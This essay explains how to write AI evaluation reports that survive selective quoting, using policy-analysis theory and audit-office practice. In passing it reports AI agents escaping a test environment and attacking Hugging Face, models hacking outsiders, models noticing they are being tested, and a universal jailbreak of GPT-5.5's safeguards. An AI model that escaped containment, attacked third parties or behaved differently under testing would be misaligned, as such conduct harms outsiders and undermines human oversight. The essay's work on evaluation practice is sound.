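# Writing AI evaluation reports that withstand scrutiny and selective citation

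## What an AI evaluation report is, who reads it and how it can be misused

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI system, and an evaluation report is any document that presents and interprets the results of such tests. The systems are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, with access to tools, carry out long tasks on their own. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable models, test each new one before release and publish some of their findings. Government institutes and private testing organisations also publish findings.

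A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, whether or not it would do so in normal use. For example, it might test whether a model can find a way into a bank's network. A safety evaluation measures how a system behaves, or how well its safeguards hold, where harm is possible. It might test whether the model refuses when someone asks it to break into the bank. In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi (2026) insists on separating the two, because a model can be highly capable in a dangerous field while its developer presents the product, with filters and monitoring around it, as adequately safe, and both claims can be true.

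### From a test to a headline

Several people pass on an evaluation result before the public hears of it, and each leaves something out. In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to know whether its new model could help criminals break into company networks.

1. The developer assembles a task set of 100 break-in exercises with known solutions. Real networks have staff who notice intruders, and the exercises have none.
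2. Its testers settle the elicitation, meaning the effort they put into getting the model's best performance through prompting, tools and repeated attempts. They allow one attempt per exercise. Nobody learns what twenty attempts would have achieved.
3. They count a score: the model solves 83 of the 100. The number does not show which 17 it failed, and those may be the only ones that resemble a real attack.
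4. They compare the score with a threshold, a level of capability or risk that a developer or regulator fixes in advance as the point at which it will act. Here the threshold is 85, so they record "not reached". The narrow margin disappears.
5. They interpret: "The model gives attackers no meaningful help." But they tested the model alone, never a criminal working with it.
6. An editor summarises the chapter on page one as "Cyber risk: low".
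7. A journalist writes "New AI is no use to hackers, tests find". A second journalist, who stopped reading at the score, writes "AI cracks 83% of hacking tests".

Both headline writers worked from the same document, but only the second headline is accurate. Samadi accepts that developers have to condense, since no public document can hold the full internal record. But he demands that readers be able to follow each step from task to result to threshold to judgement.

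The fourth step also has a statistical problem. A confidence interval is a range around a measured score that allows for chance in the choice of questions. If testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh sets of similar questions and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in every 100 of those intervals would contain the model's true success rate. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department, gives the example of 83 correct answers out of 100, for which the interval runs from 74% to 89%. The invented threshold of 85 falls inside that range, so the data cannot settle whether the model is above or below it. ISED warns that, for the same reason, a model that scores 87 may be no better than one that scores 83. The interval accounts only for chance, though. If the testers use a second AI model to mark the answers and it misreads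 refusals as failures, every score shifts and the interval does not reflect the error.

OpenAI's 2024 persuasion tests of GPT-4o are an example of the sixth step. OpenAI tested whether the model could persuade people and compared it with articles and recordings made by humans. Under thresholds OpenAI had fixed beforehand, the voice version was low risk and the text version "marginally" crossed from low into medium. The scorecard at the head of the section reads "Persuasion Score: Medium". OpenAI printed the qualifications directly underneath, so it concealed nothing. Still, Samadi's observation that the category is repeated more easily than the qualification seems right, because a headline has room for a one-word label but not for a difference between voice and text.

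An evaluation report can also mislead because the test measures the wrong thing. Anthropic made this point about its own work in a November 2026 post. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company wrote that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Anthropic's example was a test that counts refusals in conversations about suicide. A model that refuses every such conversation scores well but leaves a person in crisis without help. Such a test lacks what researchers call construct validity, which means that a score measures what it is labeled as measuring.

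### Who writes the report, who pays and who approves it

| Kind of report | Who writes it | Who pays | Who approves the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Risk report | The developer | The developer | The developer, in some cases after outside review |
| Third-party report | An outside evaluator | The evaluator, a donor or the developer | The evaluator, though the developer may be able to remove passages |
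| Government evaluation | A public institute | Taxpayers | The institute, which depends on the developer for access |

A system card, also called a model card or model report, is the document a developer publishes with a new model. It collects capability and safety results, and has grown very long. The card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June 2026, ran to 319 pages. The blogger Zvi, who reviews these cards for specialists, admitted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to skipping parts of it. Most other readers will see the summary and whatever someone else chose to quote.

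In a risk report, a developer argues how large the risks from its systems are and why it accepts them. Anthropic committed to publishing one every three to six months under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework. Each report is to cover how harm could occur, the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk. The company promised only to work towards regular outside review. Zvi noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can rewrite the policy whenever it likes, which leaves readers relying on trust.

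A third-party evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests its systems or reviews its claims. These evaluators vary in how independent they are. In November 2026 the non-profit METR published a review of how fast Anthropic develops its models. Anthropic had invited the researchers in, supplied internal data and staff interviews, and redacted the text before publication. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had complete freedom over its conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The start-up Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Gray Swan has also built 12 tests jointly with Nvidia, whose models it scores. An Nvidia model came last in a Gray Swan test of resistance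 to hidden malicious instructions, so there was no visible leniency in that test, but readers still need to know about the collaboration.

Public funding removes one conflict of interest, but evaluators may still lack the access they need. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026 and found a universal jailbreak, a general way around the safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and reported that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), and OpenAI alone decided on the release.

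Readers often cannot tell which of these arrangements produced a report. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports from developers and outside bodies and found that 17 contained nothing on how the evaluators were chosen or paid.

### Why the reports came to matter, and to whom

AI evaluation reports interested mainly specialists until decisions began to depend on them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that relies on internal controls and outside auditors. By then OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped a test environment and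 attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that analysts expected to exceed a trillion dollars.

Developers are the first readers. They want to find weaknesses while they can still fix them, and Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* gives this as a main reason so much testing stays in-house. Developers also want permission to launch and something to show customers, and Staufer and colleagues warn that companies under evaluation have strong incentives to influence how results appear.

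Regulators and legislators have little time and often no technical staff. For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues interviewed 12 people who work with evaluations. Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted enough detail to rerun a test. The policy readers wanted a clear takeaway, and all of them raised the question of who had reported the result. That question matters because, in the public record the paper assembled, 98.2% of model-test pairings had a score reported by only one party. Legislators also receive developers' own interpretations of events. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which its models hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to a critic's list that Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

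Investors look for anything that could destroy the value of their shares. Companies describe such risks at length, partly because shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk the company disclosed. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a version of Anthropic's prospectus with roughly 80 of its 261 pages on risks and 48 on the business itself. CBS News counted 93 pages of risks in the public filing in October (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). One of the risks is that models may notice that someone is testing them, which Anthropic told investors "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

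Campaigners look for admissions. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop what they regard as unlawful and dangerous development. They built the opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) largely from the companies' own words, including a passage from an amended version of Anthropic's prospectus about harm so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. Anthropic wrote the passage to warn shareholders, and within the week the groups were using it to argue for an injunction.

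Courts ask the narrower question of whether a company's public statements matched what it knew and did. California's attorney general alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled people with assurances about secure test environments and constant monitoring. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports that Florida's attorney general alleges OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for one week when months were needed. These are accusations, not findings, but they show that lawyers compare each sentence of a safety document with the company's internal records.

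Journalists do something similar, but faster and in public. They need a contrast that fits in a sentence, such as one between an old commitment and a new release. On the day Claude Opus 4 came out, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared the launch with Anthropic's 2023 promise to define the next safety level before reaching the current one. Anthropic replied that it had since revised the policy.

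### Four kinds of misuse

Selective citation means quoting a true part of a report so that readers draw a conclusion the whole report does not support. For example, an opponent of OpenAI could quote the six-hour jailbreak from the GPT-5.5 tests and omit the repair. AISI was unable to check that repair, which a salesman could leave out when quoting it.

Stretching a result beyond its scope means applying it to a system or use that the test did not cover. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their safety tests on each other's models, and some OpenAI models gave detailed help with drug synthesis and biological weapons. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that the testers had special access with relaxed filters and that both companies stressed that the tests were artificial. Claiming that ChatGPT gives its users bioweapon recipes would stretch that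 result to users without that access. Authors can also stretch their own results through spin, which is wording that makes a result look stronger or more favourable than the data allow.

Discrediting the authors or the method means attacking motives, funding or competence to avoid addressing the finding. In an invented example, a critic who disputes none of METR's figures says, "METR was Anthropic's guest, so its figures are worthless."

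Suppression means keeping an unwelcome finding from readers by blocking publication, delaying it or redacting the report. Redaction is the removal of information from a report before it is published, usually at the developer's request. A developer that removed the one failed test and left the nine passes would be suppressing a finding. Many redactions have better reasons. ISED itself advises evaluators to withhold attack methods and test questions, although this somewhat reduces evidence transparency, the practice of publishing the evidence behind a conclusion so that readers can judge it for themselves. McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's review by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others to speed up. He also conceded that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic had chosen. This is a small example of trade-off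 disclosure, which means stating openly what harm or risk was accepted, for what benefit, and by whom. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the trade-off was justified, because the evidence they would need is redacted.

Harsh criticism can still be legitimate. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes developers for publishing strong results on dangerous tasks without explaining why those results indicate safety. A developer can answer that by supplying the explanation. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of a later Anthropic card, Zvi discussed a biology exercise in which Anthropic had found that the new model helped teams more than its predecessor did, but not enough to cross the company's next threshold. Zvi agreed with the verdict but asked what higher number would have changed it. On a second threshold, concerning AI that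 speeds up AI research, he rejected Anthropic's verdict and cited METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration as evidence against it. He wrote that passage under a heading about gaslighting, but the criticism was fair because he identified the claim and the contrary evidence, and Anthropic could reply to both.

Questions about money and independence are also legitimate. Transformer based its complaint that OpenAI was "grading its own homework" on the specific fact that AISI could not test the final safeguards. ISED wants evaluators to disclose their ties to the developer before anyone asks. Criticism becomes unfair when a critic uses those ties as a reason not to read the results.

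## What the theory of policy analysis says about writing for hostile readers

Policy analysts had hostile readers long before AI developers did. They advise governments on matters such as river pollution and prison sentences, and their advice is usually attacked by someone who stands to lose money from it. From the 1970s onwards, a handful of scholars asked what analysts can properly claim to such readers and how to write it down. They disagree on whether authors may consider how a report is likely to be used when they write it, and AI evaluators face the same choice.

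### From data to conclusion

Giandomenico Majone thought that policy analysts misunderstood their job. In a passage from his 1989 book *Evidence, Argument, and Persuasion in the Policy Process*, which Milan reprints in *Producers of policy arguments*, he compared the analyst to a lawyer rather than an engineer, because analysts produce arguments. He wrote that nobody can rigorously prove a government should choose one option unless everyone already agrees on how to frame the problem and has no conflicting interests in it.

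This applies to AI evaluation too, even though a score of 83 out of 100 is a measurement that anyone with the test can repeat, because people usually fight over what the score means for a release rather than the score itself. Deciding what it means takes several more judgements, which Majone separates in *The Craft of Applied Systems Analysis* (1980). Data are the first records, which in an AI test would be the transcripts of the model's output. Analysts turn data into information by summarising it, for example by counting successes. Information becomes evidence when an author uses it in an argument to convince somebody, and the argument leads to a conclusion.

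An author can go wrong at any of these steps while getting the others right. Majone and Quade (1980) retell in *Pitfalls of Analysis* how an economist discovered that Austrian profits had risen exactly as fast as wages. He had forgotten that the statisticians, lacking figures for profits, had assumed that they moved with wages. An AI evaluator would make the same mistake by estimating a model's missing scores on one hacking test from its scores on another, and then reporting that the two tests agree.

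In their other example, engineers measured pollution in the Delaware estuary by the oxygen dissolved in the water, because sanitary engineers always had. That measure singled out the industrial stretch between Philadelphia and Wilmington for cleaning, although nobody had reason to think that an affordable rise in oxygen would make it any better for recreation. Testers run the same risk if they choose multiple-choice questions to measure biological danger because a computer can mark them. Their numbers may all be right and still have little to do with what a person could make in a laboratory.

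Majone adds that going back to the data often doesn't settle whether evidence is strong enough. If a critic objects that practice networks are easier to attack than real ones, a developer can't answer the objection by proving that it marked the exercises correctly.

He does pass on professional advice for dealing with such critics. An analyst should work through the problem once to find out what to recommend, and a second time to make the recommendation convincing to an intelligent opponent. One technique for the second round is a fortiori analysis, which means slanting the doubtful assumptions against one's own conclusion to see whether it survives. A developer who believes that a model falls below a danger threshold would allow it twenty attempts per exercise instead of one, remove its refusals and count doubtful answers as successes. If the score still stays below the threshold, critics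 can't attribute the result to favorable choices on those points. The advice depends on doing the first round properly, though, because an analyst who had fixed the recommendation in advance could still carry out the second round perfectly.

### What officials do with a study

Carol Weiss's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) describes seven ways of thinking about how governments use research. Later writers often reduce them to three.

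In instrumental use, somebody reads a study and acts on it. For example, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in response to test results. In conceptual use, the study changes how people see a problem, but no particular decision follows. A legislator may forget every score in a system card but remember for years that models can notice when someone is testing them. Conaway cites Weiss's 1977 observation that officials use research more to orient themselves than to find solutions.

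In symbolic or political use, the reader already holds a position and wants support for it. *The Political Use of Evidence and Its Contribution to Democratic Discourse*, a study of Swiss referendum campaigns, describes such use as arguably much more frequent than instrumental use, but notes that few researchers have examined it empirically. An official who would rather not act can also make political use of an evaluation that has no findings yet, by saying that it is under way and everyone should wait for it.

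Using a study as ammunition need not be dishonest. The campaigners who quoted Anthropic's prospectus in their lawsuit already opposed the company's work, but they quoted Anthropic's own words about a risk it had chosen to describe. Weiss thought that when an evaluator offers one best answer to people whose interests conflict, either one side uses it as ammunition or everyone ignores it.

The official with a decision to make may therefore be a less typical reader of an AI evaluation than its author imagines. This is another reason to choose labels such as "medium risk" carefully, since people who never saw the number can remember the label.

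### Putting the trade-off on the page

*A Practical Guide for Policy Analysis* (Bardach, 2012) divides policy analysis into an "Eightfold Path": define the problem, assemble evidence, construct alternatives, select criteria, project the outcomes, confront the trade-offs, decide, and tell the story. By this count, an AI evaluation report that stops at a score has completed only the first two steps.

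Bardach calls projecting outcomes the hardest step and says that analysts often avoid it and disguise the omission. One group of his students had a client who needed to know which adult school programmes to cut, and they wrote a defence of adult schooling instead. Another student proposed a drug counselling service and, when Bardach doubted that it would achieve much, replied that he meant an "effective" one. He had put the hoped-for result into the name. Calling a measure a "safeguard" in an AI report has the same defect, because it implies that the measure keeps people safe before anyone has shown that it does.

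Suppose a developer has a model that finds security flaws in software. Defenders want it so they can repair the flaws, and criminals want it so they can break in. An outcomes matrix shows how each of the developer's options affects the results that readers care about. The invented figures below show what the developer expects over three months, compared with not releasing the model at all.

| Option | Extra flaws repaired | Extra flaws exploited by criminals |
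|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 600 | 60 |
| Release to vetted security teams only | 350 | 15 |
| No release | 0 | 0 |

Opening the model to everyone, instead of only to vetted teams, adds 250 repairs but also 45 exploited flaws, so neither form of release is better on both counts. Open release makes sense only to someone who would accept one more exploited flaw for every five or six more repairs. A reader can accept or reject that rate, but can't judge a claim that "the benefits outweigh the risks" without one.

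In practice nobody would know these numbers so exactly. Bardach handles uncertainty with break-even analysis. His example is a youth guidance programme that costs $1 million and has an unknown effect on how many young people go to jail. The analyst first asks what the smallest reduction is that would justify the cost. Bardach, going by his own values, says 15%. The analyst then asks whether anything known about such programmes makes 15% plausible. An AI developer could likewise work out how many exploited flaws would make the vetted release a mistake, and then ask whether its vetting could let that many through.

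An opponent can still quote the matrix as "Company expects 60 more hacks". Some readers will also be angry that anyone weighed the harm at all, a reaction that psychologists study as taboo trade-offs. Bardach tells analysts to expect both supporters and opponents among their readers, and still to avoid euphemisms for harsh realities.

His last step, telling the story, includes gauging the audience and checking that an imaginary "Grandma Bessie" could follow the explanation. Plain language suits a summary, but it can lose precision. In *Policies as Theories* (1980), Majone recounts how the early communist government of Poland tried to draft laws that workers and peasants could understand. The simpler wording lost the systematic connections between rules, and the courts applied them less predictably. An AI report can avoid this by keeping exact definitions in the body and referring to them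 in the plain summary.

### Claiming more certainty than the tests give

Bardach also describes a "51–49 principle": in the middle of a policy fight, people who are 51% confident act as if they were 100% confident, purely in self-defence, and sometimes mislead themselves. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), the economist Charles Manski names six resulting practices by which analysts express a certainty that their data cannot support. His later book, *Public Policy in an Uncertain World*, matches several of them to cases.

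A conventional certitude is a prediction that people generally accept as true, though it may not be. Manski's example is the Congressional Budget Office's estimates of how pending laws will affect the US budget. Congress treats these estimates as settled, and Manski would prefer intervals. People can come to treat a developer's danger threshold the same way, arguing about whether a model scored above or below 85 and forgetting that someone had to choose 85.

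Dueling certitudes are contradictory predictions from analysts who start with different assumptions. Manski cites rival reports on illegal drugs from two research organisations, RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Two AI evaluators could contradict each other in the same way if one allowed a model one attempt, the other allowed it fifty, and both reported what the model "can do" without mentioning the number of attempts.

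An analyst who picks assumptions to reach a conclusion fixed in advance conflates science and advocacy. The book's example is Milton Friedman's case for school vouchers. A developer who saw the score and then chose a threshold to allow a launch would be doing the same.

Wishful extrapolation means applying a result to new circumstances on assumptions too weak to justify doing so. Manski discusses drug approval, where regulators have to infer from trial volunteers how a drug will affect other patients. AI testers make a similar inference when they use a model's performance against an undefended practice network to judge the threat it poses to a bank. They may overstate the danger, or understate it if real attackers would have better tools than the testers gave the model.

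Illogical certitude comes from a plain error in reasoning, and an AI example is "We found no dangerous behaviour, so the model has none." Media overreach, the last of the six, is premature or exaggerated public reporting. "AI cracks 83% of hacking tests" would be a mild example.

Manski's remedy is to start from assumptions that almost nobody disputes, report the whole range of answers that the data then allow, and add stronger assumptions one at a time so that readers can see what each contributes. Suppose testers set a model 200 break-in exercises. It attempts 160 of them, solves 96 and refuses the other 40. Since this is a capability evaluation, the refusals matter. If *x* is the number of refused exercises that the model could have solved, its true score is

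(96 + *x*) / 200, where *x* lies between 0 and 40.

The score is therefore somewhere between 48% and 68%. A developer will report 48% if they count refusals as failures, or 60% (96 out of 160) if they leave them out. A suspicious critic will count refusals as successes and report 68%. If the danger threshold is 65%, we cannot tell from the data which side of it the model is on.

The developer might now assume that the model would do no better on the exercises it refused than on those it attempted. Then *x* is at most 24, the upper bound falls to 60%, and the model is below the threshold. Because this assumption is explicit, a critic can challenge it directly by arguing that the model may have refused the most openly criminal exercises, which need not be the hardest. The developer can reply by running the 40 exercises on a copy of the model without refusal training. Running more exercises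 of the same kind would not help. It would narrow the confidence interval for chance, but if the model refused a fifth of 20,000 exercises, the gap between the bounds would still be 20 points.

*The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, a later paper by Manski, considers the appeal of false certainty, including the way it simplifies decisions, and concludes that it has a place in certain limited contexts at most. Officials may still complain that they need a number. A more awkward objection for AI evaluators is that developers can use a range as an excuse. A developer who reports "48% to 68%, inconclusive" and then launches has treated an inconclusive result as safe without saying so. So the author should state before the test what will happen if the range straddles the threshold.

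### How opponents take a report apart

In *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science* (1987), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of how governments use science, examined American disputes over chemicals that may cause cancer. When a regulation depended on scientific claims, participants in the rulemaking took those claims apart and exposed whatever was weak or uncertain in them. The regulator then had to rebuild a plausible scientific case, or its final decision would lack legitimacy.

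Suppose a regulation relies on tumours in rats fed large doses of a chemical. The manufacturer asks whether rats resemble people, whether small doses do any harm, and who examined the tumours. These are fair questions, and the agency can't answer any of them completely. Opponents of an AI evaluation can ask the same kind of questions about its practice networks and its marking. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, Jasanoff attributes this weakness to the fact that science done for regulators has to meet standards of both knowledge and good policy, so people can attack it on either ground.

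Hostile readers also attack predictably. In American rule-making, Jasanoff writes, critics often accuse agencies of either "bad science" or bending science to politics, and the usual proposed remedy for both is more review by independent scientists. But her 1987 article lists peer review among the concepts the parties fight over. She found that all the parties drew the line between science and policy wherever it gave them the right to interpret the results. An AI developer that calls its danger threshold a technical matter keeps outsiders from having a say in it, while a campaigner who calls it a political choice lets them in. If the developer hires an outside reviewer, the two sides may simply argue about who chose the reviewer instead.

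Jasanoff (2020) writes in *Judgment Under Siege* that assessments of complex risks typically have no single correct outcome on which everyone agrees. Careful writing is still useful against an opponent determined to dispute everything, because some claims are much harder to dispute than others. "The model solved 96 of the 160 exercises it attempted" is much harder to dispute than "The model gives attackers no meaningful help." If a developer keeps these two claims separate, it can lose the argument about the second and still rely on the first.

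### May the author write for effect?

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, sorts experts by how they affect other people's choices. A pure scientist publishes findings and stays out of policy. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?*, a science arbiter answers policymakers' factual questions and makes no recommendation unless they ask for one. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, ideally to one option. Pielke's honest broker, the title figure of his best-known book, tries to "expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice" and leaves decision-makers to reduce it according to their own values (quoted in Adler, 2007, *Devaluing Science*).

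A government institute that tests a new model could take any of these roles. It would be an arbiter if it answered a minister's question about whether the model can break into a defended network. It would be an advocate if it urged her to block the release, and a broker if it gave her something like the matrix above. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke adds a fifth role, the stealth issue advocate, who hides a political preference behind scientific claims. A developer who writes "Our tests show that the model is safe to release" may be doing this, because tests cannot show how much risk the public should accept.

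Majone argues in *Policies as Theories* that evaluators also formulate the goals, weight them and choose the yardsticks, though they like to think that they supply hard facts. An AI evaluator shapes her report a great deal when she picks the exercises, the number of attempts and the threshold. Ignoring her readers does not undo those choices, and it lets whoever quotes her first decide what to emphasize. Majone and Quade also point out that many good studies have had no visible effect on policy, while technically poor ones have sometimes drawn attention to a problem and led to a suitable response.

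Majone defends persuasion as long as it supports rational analysis and does not replace it. He thinks it is legitimate when old habits of thought keep people from accepting good arguments, when argument alone would be too slow for a timely decision, and when the full evidence does not exist yet. Galileo had to persuade people that the earth moves long before anyone could make the decisive observations. An evaluator who suspects a danger that current tests cannot establish might well feel she is in a similar position.

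Majone sees "nothing intrinsically reprehensible" in choosing the combination of facts, values and methods that suits a particular audience. Critics had accused Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, of using cost-effectiveness studies to argue against his opponents in Congress over antiballistic missiles when his own objections were based on other reasons. Majone did not say whether the charge was true, but replied that offering reasons other than one's own is not necessarily dishonest.

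Pielke and Manski give reasons to resist this. Readers cannot see which facts the author left out to suit them, and if they find out later, they will doubt the remaining facts as well. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Pielke has accused even the UN's climate panel of stealth advocacy for slipping assumptions into its analysis. The Galileo example is also weaker than it looks, because Majone's permission covers people who turned out to be wrong as well as Galileo, who turned out to be right, and they were often just as sure of themselves. Majone himself mentions nuclear safety, where experts disagreed and both sides could have claimed his permission.

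Majone's defenders can answer that the honest broker has the same problem, because somebody has to decide which options go into the matrix. A developer who never lists "do not release" has advocated by omission. Jasanoff's findings support them, since the people who announce where science ends usually have a stake in the answer. Pielke replies that "honest" refers to a commitment to clarify the options and that nobody should dwell on the word. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* adds that brokers are more often organisations than individuals, which helps if the organisation contains people who disagree.

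A reviewer in American Scientist traces this to two ideas of democracy in Pielke's book. In the first, which Pielke names after James Madison, experts join the contest of interests like anybody else, and the public gains from the contest. In the second, which he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, experts clarify the options so that others can choose. Pielke considers brokers unnecessary where advocacy groups together already cover the available choices.

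That concession offers a way to settle the matter for AI reports, because Majone's comparison with a lawyer depends on the same condition. A lawyer may argue one side because an opponent sees the evidence and argues the other. Readers of AI evaluations seldom have such an opponent. The developer controls the model and often the tests, and Reuel and colleagues found that a second party has hardly ever reported its own score. A campaign group that argues from published results can reasonably write as an advocate, since anyone can check its claims against the originals. A developer, or an institute with privileged access, does not have the same freedom. It may choose the order, wording and comparisons to suit its likely readers, and it may answer misreadings in advance, but it should choose the same exercises, thresholds and published results whoever the readers are.

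Majone and Bardach both advise fitting the argument to its audience, but in practice an AI developer cannot keep its audiences separate. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, reached the company's opponents as easily as its shareholders.

Majone also suggests that when nobody can verify that a conclusion is correct, people judge it by the procedure that produced it, and that they will accept an unwelcome result more readily if they accepted the procedure first. Manski and Pielke could probably agree. Audit offices, statistics agencies and the climate panel have written such procedures down.

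## How audit offices, statistics agencies and the climate panel protect their reports

Auditors who examine US government programmes follow the Yellow Book, a set of standards written by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They expect officials to dispute a bad result because it may lead to a loss of funding. The current edition, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), applies to performance audits that begin on or after 15 December 2025. Performance audits assess whether a programme works as it should, rather than whether its accounts add up, so they are the type of audit most similar to an AI evaluation.

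### Findings in four parts

Under the Yellow Book, a full finding has four elements. The criteria are the required or desired state, such as a legal duty or a benchmark. The condition is the situation the auditors found. The cause is the reason the two differ, and the effect is the consequence of that difference.

Suppose a law gives a benefits office 30 days to decide each claim. Auditors look at 200 claims and find that 60 took longer. They trace the delays to a manager who had moved staff to another programme, and calculate that the late claimants waited an average of five extra weeks for their money. The manager can dispute any part of this, but she has to say which part. She can't dismiss the 30-day limit as the auditors' opinion, because it is in the law. Even if she proves that the staff moves didn't cause the delays, she hasn't disproved the finding that 60 claims were late.

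In GAO's terms, a score such as 83 out of 100 is only a condition, meaning a statement of what was found. If a developer publishes the score alone, readers can each judge it by their own criteria. Evaluators don't have to invent the other parts of a finding, though. GAO lets auditors report only the condition if they only set out to establish what was happening.

Several other rules make a report harder to quote selectively. Auditors should describe a limitation next to the finding it affects, as well as in the methods section. They should give the number of cases examined alongside the number of problems, and limit their conclusions if the sample can't represent the whole. They should name what they left out if readers might assume the audit was broader than it was. They should also disclose if anyone refused or seriously delayed access. An institute in AISI's position with GPT-5.5 would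 write "we could not test the final safeguards" beside the jailbreak result, where anyone quoting the repair would see it.

GAO also warns that auditors can't make up for irrelevant, invalid or unreliable evidence by collecting more of it. The same applies to a system card that runs to hundreds of pages. GAO treats evidence from an unbiased third party as generally more reliable than evidence from the managers under audit. Auditors who rely on information from those managers should find out how the managers checked it. An AI evaluator who works from a developer's internal data could likewise ask how the developer checked it and publish the answer.

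Before publication, some audit offices have an experienced auditor from outside the team trace every fact and figure back to the evidence. GAO recommends this as one way to keep a report accurate, and advises against adjectives and adverbs that imply criticism the evidence does not support. The audited office's manager has less to complain about if the report says "The office took more than 30 days on 60 of 200 claims" instead of "The office showed a shocking disregard for claimants".

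### A right of reply without a veto

Auditors have to obtain the views of the officials they audited and include those views in the report, in full or in summary. If the officials comment only orally, the auditors write a summary and let them check it. The auditors then have to judge whether each objection is valid.

In the benefits example, the manager might reply that 25 of the 60 claims were late because the claimants had sent incomplete forms, and that the law pauses the deadline in such cases. The auditors recheck the files and find that she is right about ten claims, so they change the total to 50. For the other 15, they print her objection and explain that the files contain complete forms. A journalist who hears the objection after publication can find the answer in the report.

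Inviting officials to comment on a draft protects auditors against the charge that they never asked, and it catches mistakes while the auditors can still fix them. Officials can't block a report by staying silent, because if they don't comment within a reasonable time, the auditors may publish without their comments and say so. The procedure does give a hostile agency time to prepare its publicity. That drawback seems acceptable in AI evaluation, where the developer may be the only one who knows that the testers used an outdated version of the model. But some AI developers can delete parts of outside evaluations, which is different from commenting on a draft.

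Auditors sometimes have to leave out sensitive material, such as the details of a security weakness. GAO requires them to disclose that they omitted something and why. They must also consider whether the omission distorts the results, and reword the report if it does. They may give a fuller version to the people responsible for fixing the problem. Under the same rule, an AI evaluator who had to remove one failed test from a report could not write "the model passed nine tests" in a way that implied only nine were run.

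If auditors discover after publication that their evidence was too weak, they have to tell the known users, take the report off their website and post a notice that they removed it. They then decide whether more work would let them reissue it. Opponents will quote the notice, but without it supporters would keep quoting a finding that the auditors no longer believed.

### A budget office that publishes its own errors

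Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 as an alternative to the president's budget staff. Its roughly 270 employees now publish about a thousand cost estimates for bills each year. CBO makes no policy recommendations because, as *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) explains, policy choices involve value judgments that the agency "does not and should not make".

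CBO also makes it hard for a politician to suppress an unwelcome report. Whoever requested the report receives a copy only 24 hours before its release. If they withdraw the request once the work is substantially complete, CBO publishes the report anyway.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) keeps its preliminary estimates for unpublished proposals confidential, so legislators can rewrite a proposal before anyone else sees it. This helps them write cheaper bills, but it also lets them adjust the wording until the estimate looks good. A developer who tests a model privately, changes it and publishes only the last score has the same freedom.

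In June 2025 CBO came under attack over its estimate for President Trump's tax and spending bill. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, said CBO staff had contributed to Democratic candidates (PBS, 2025). Fortune (2025) noted that some CBO employees are subject to strict ethics rules, including limits on campaign donations and political activity. The White House's *MYTHBUSTER* (2025) called the agency partisan and its estimate faulty, but in the same passage told readers to cite CBO's forecast that Trump's tariffs would cut the deficit by $2.8 trillion. A writer for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, defended the agency and accused Republican leaders of attacking it for stating facts.

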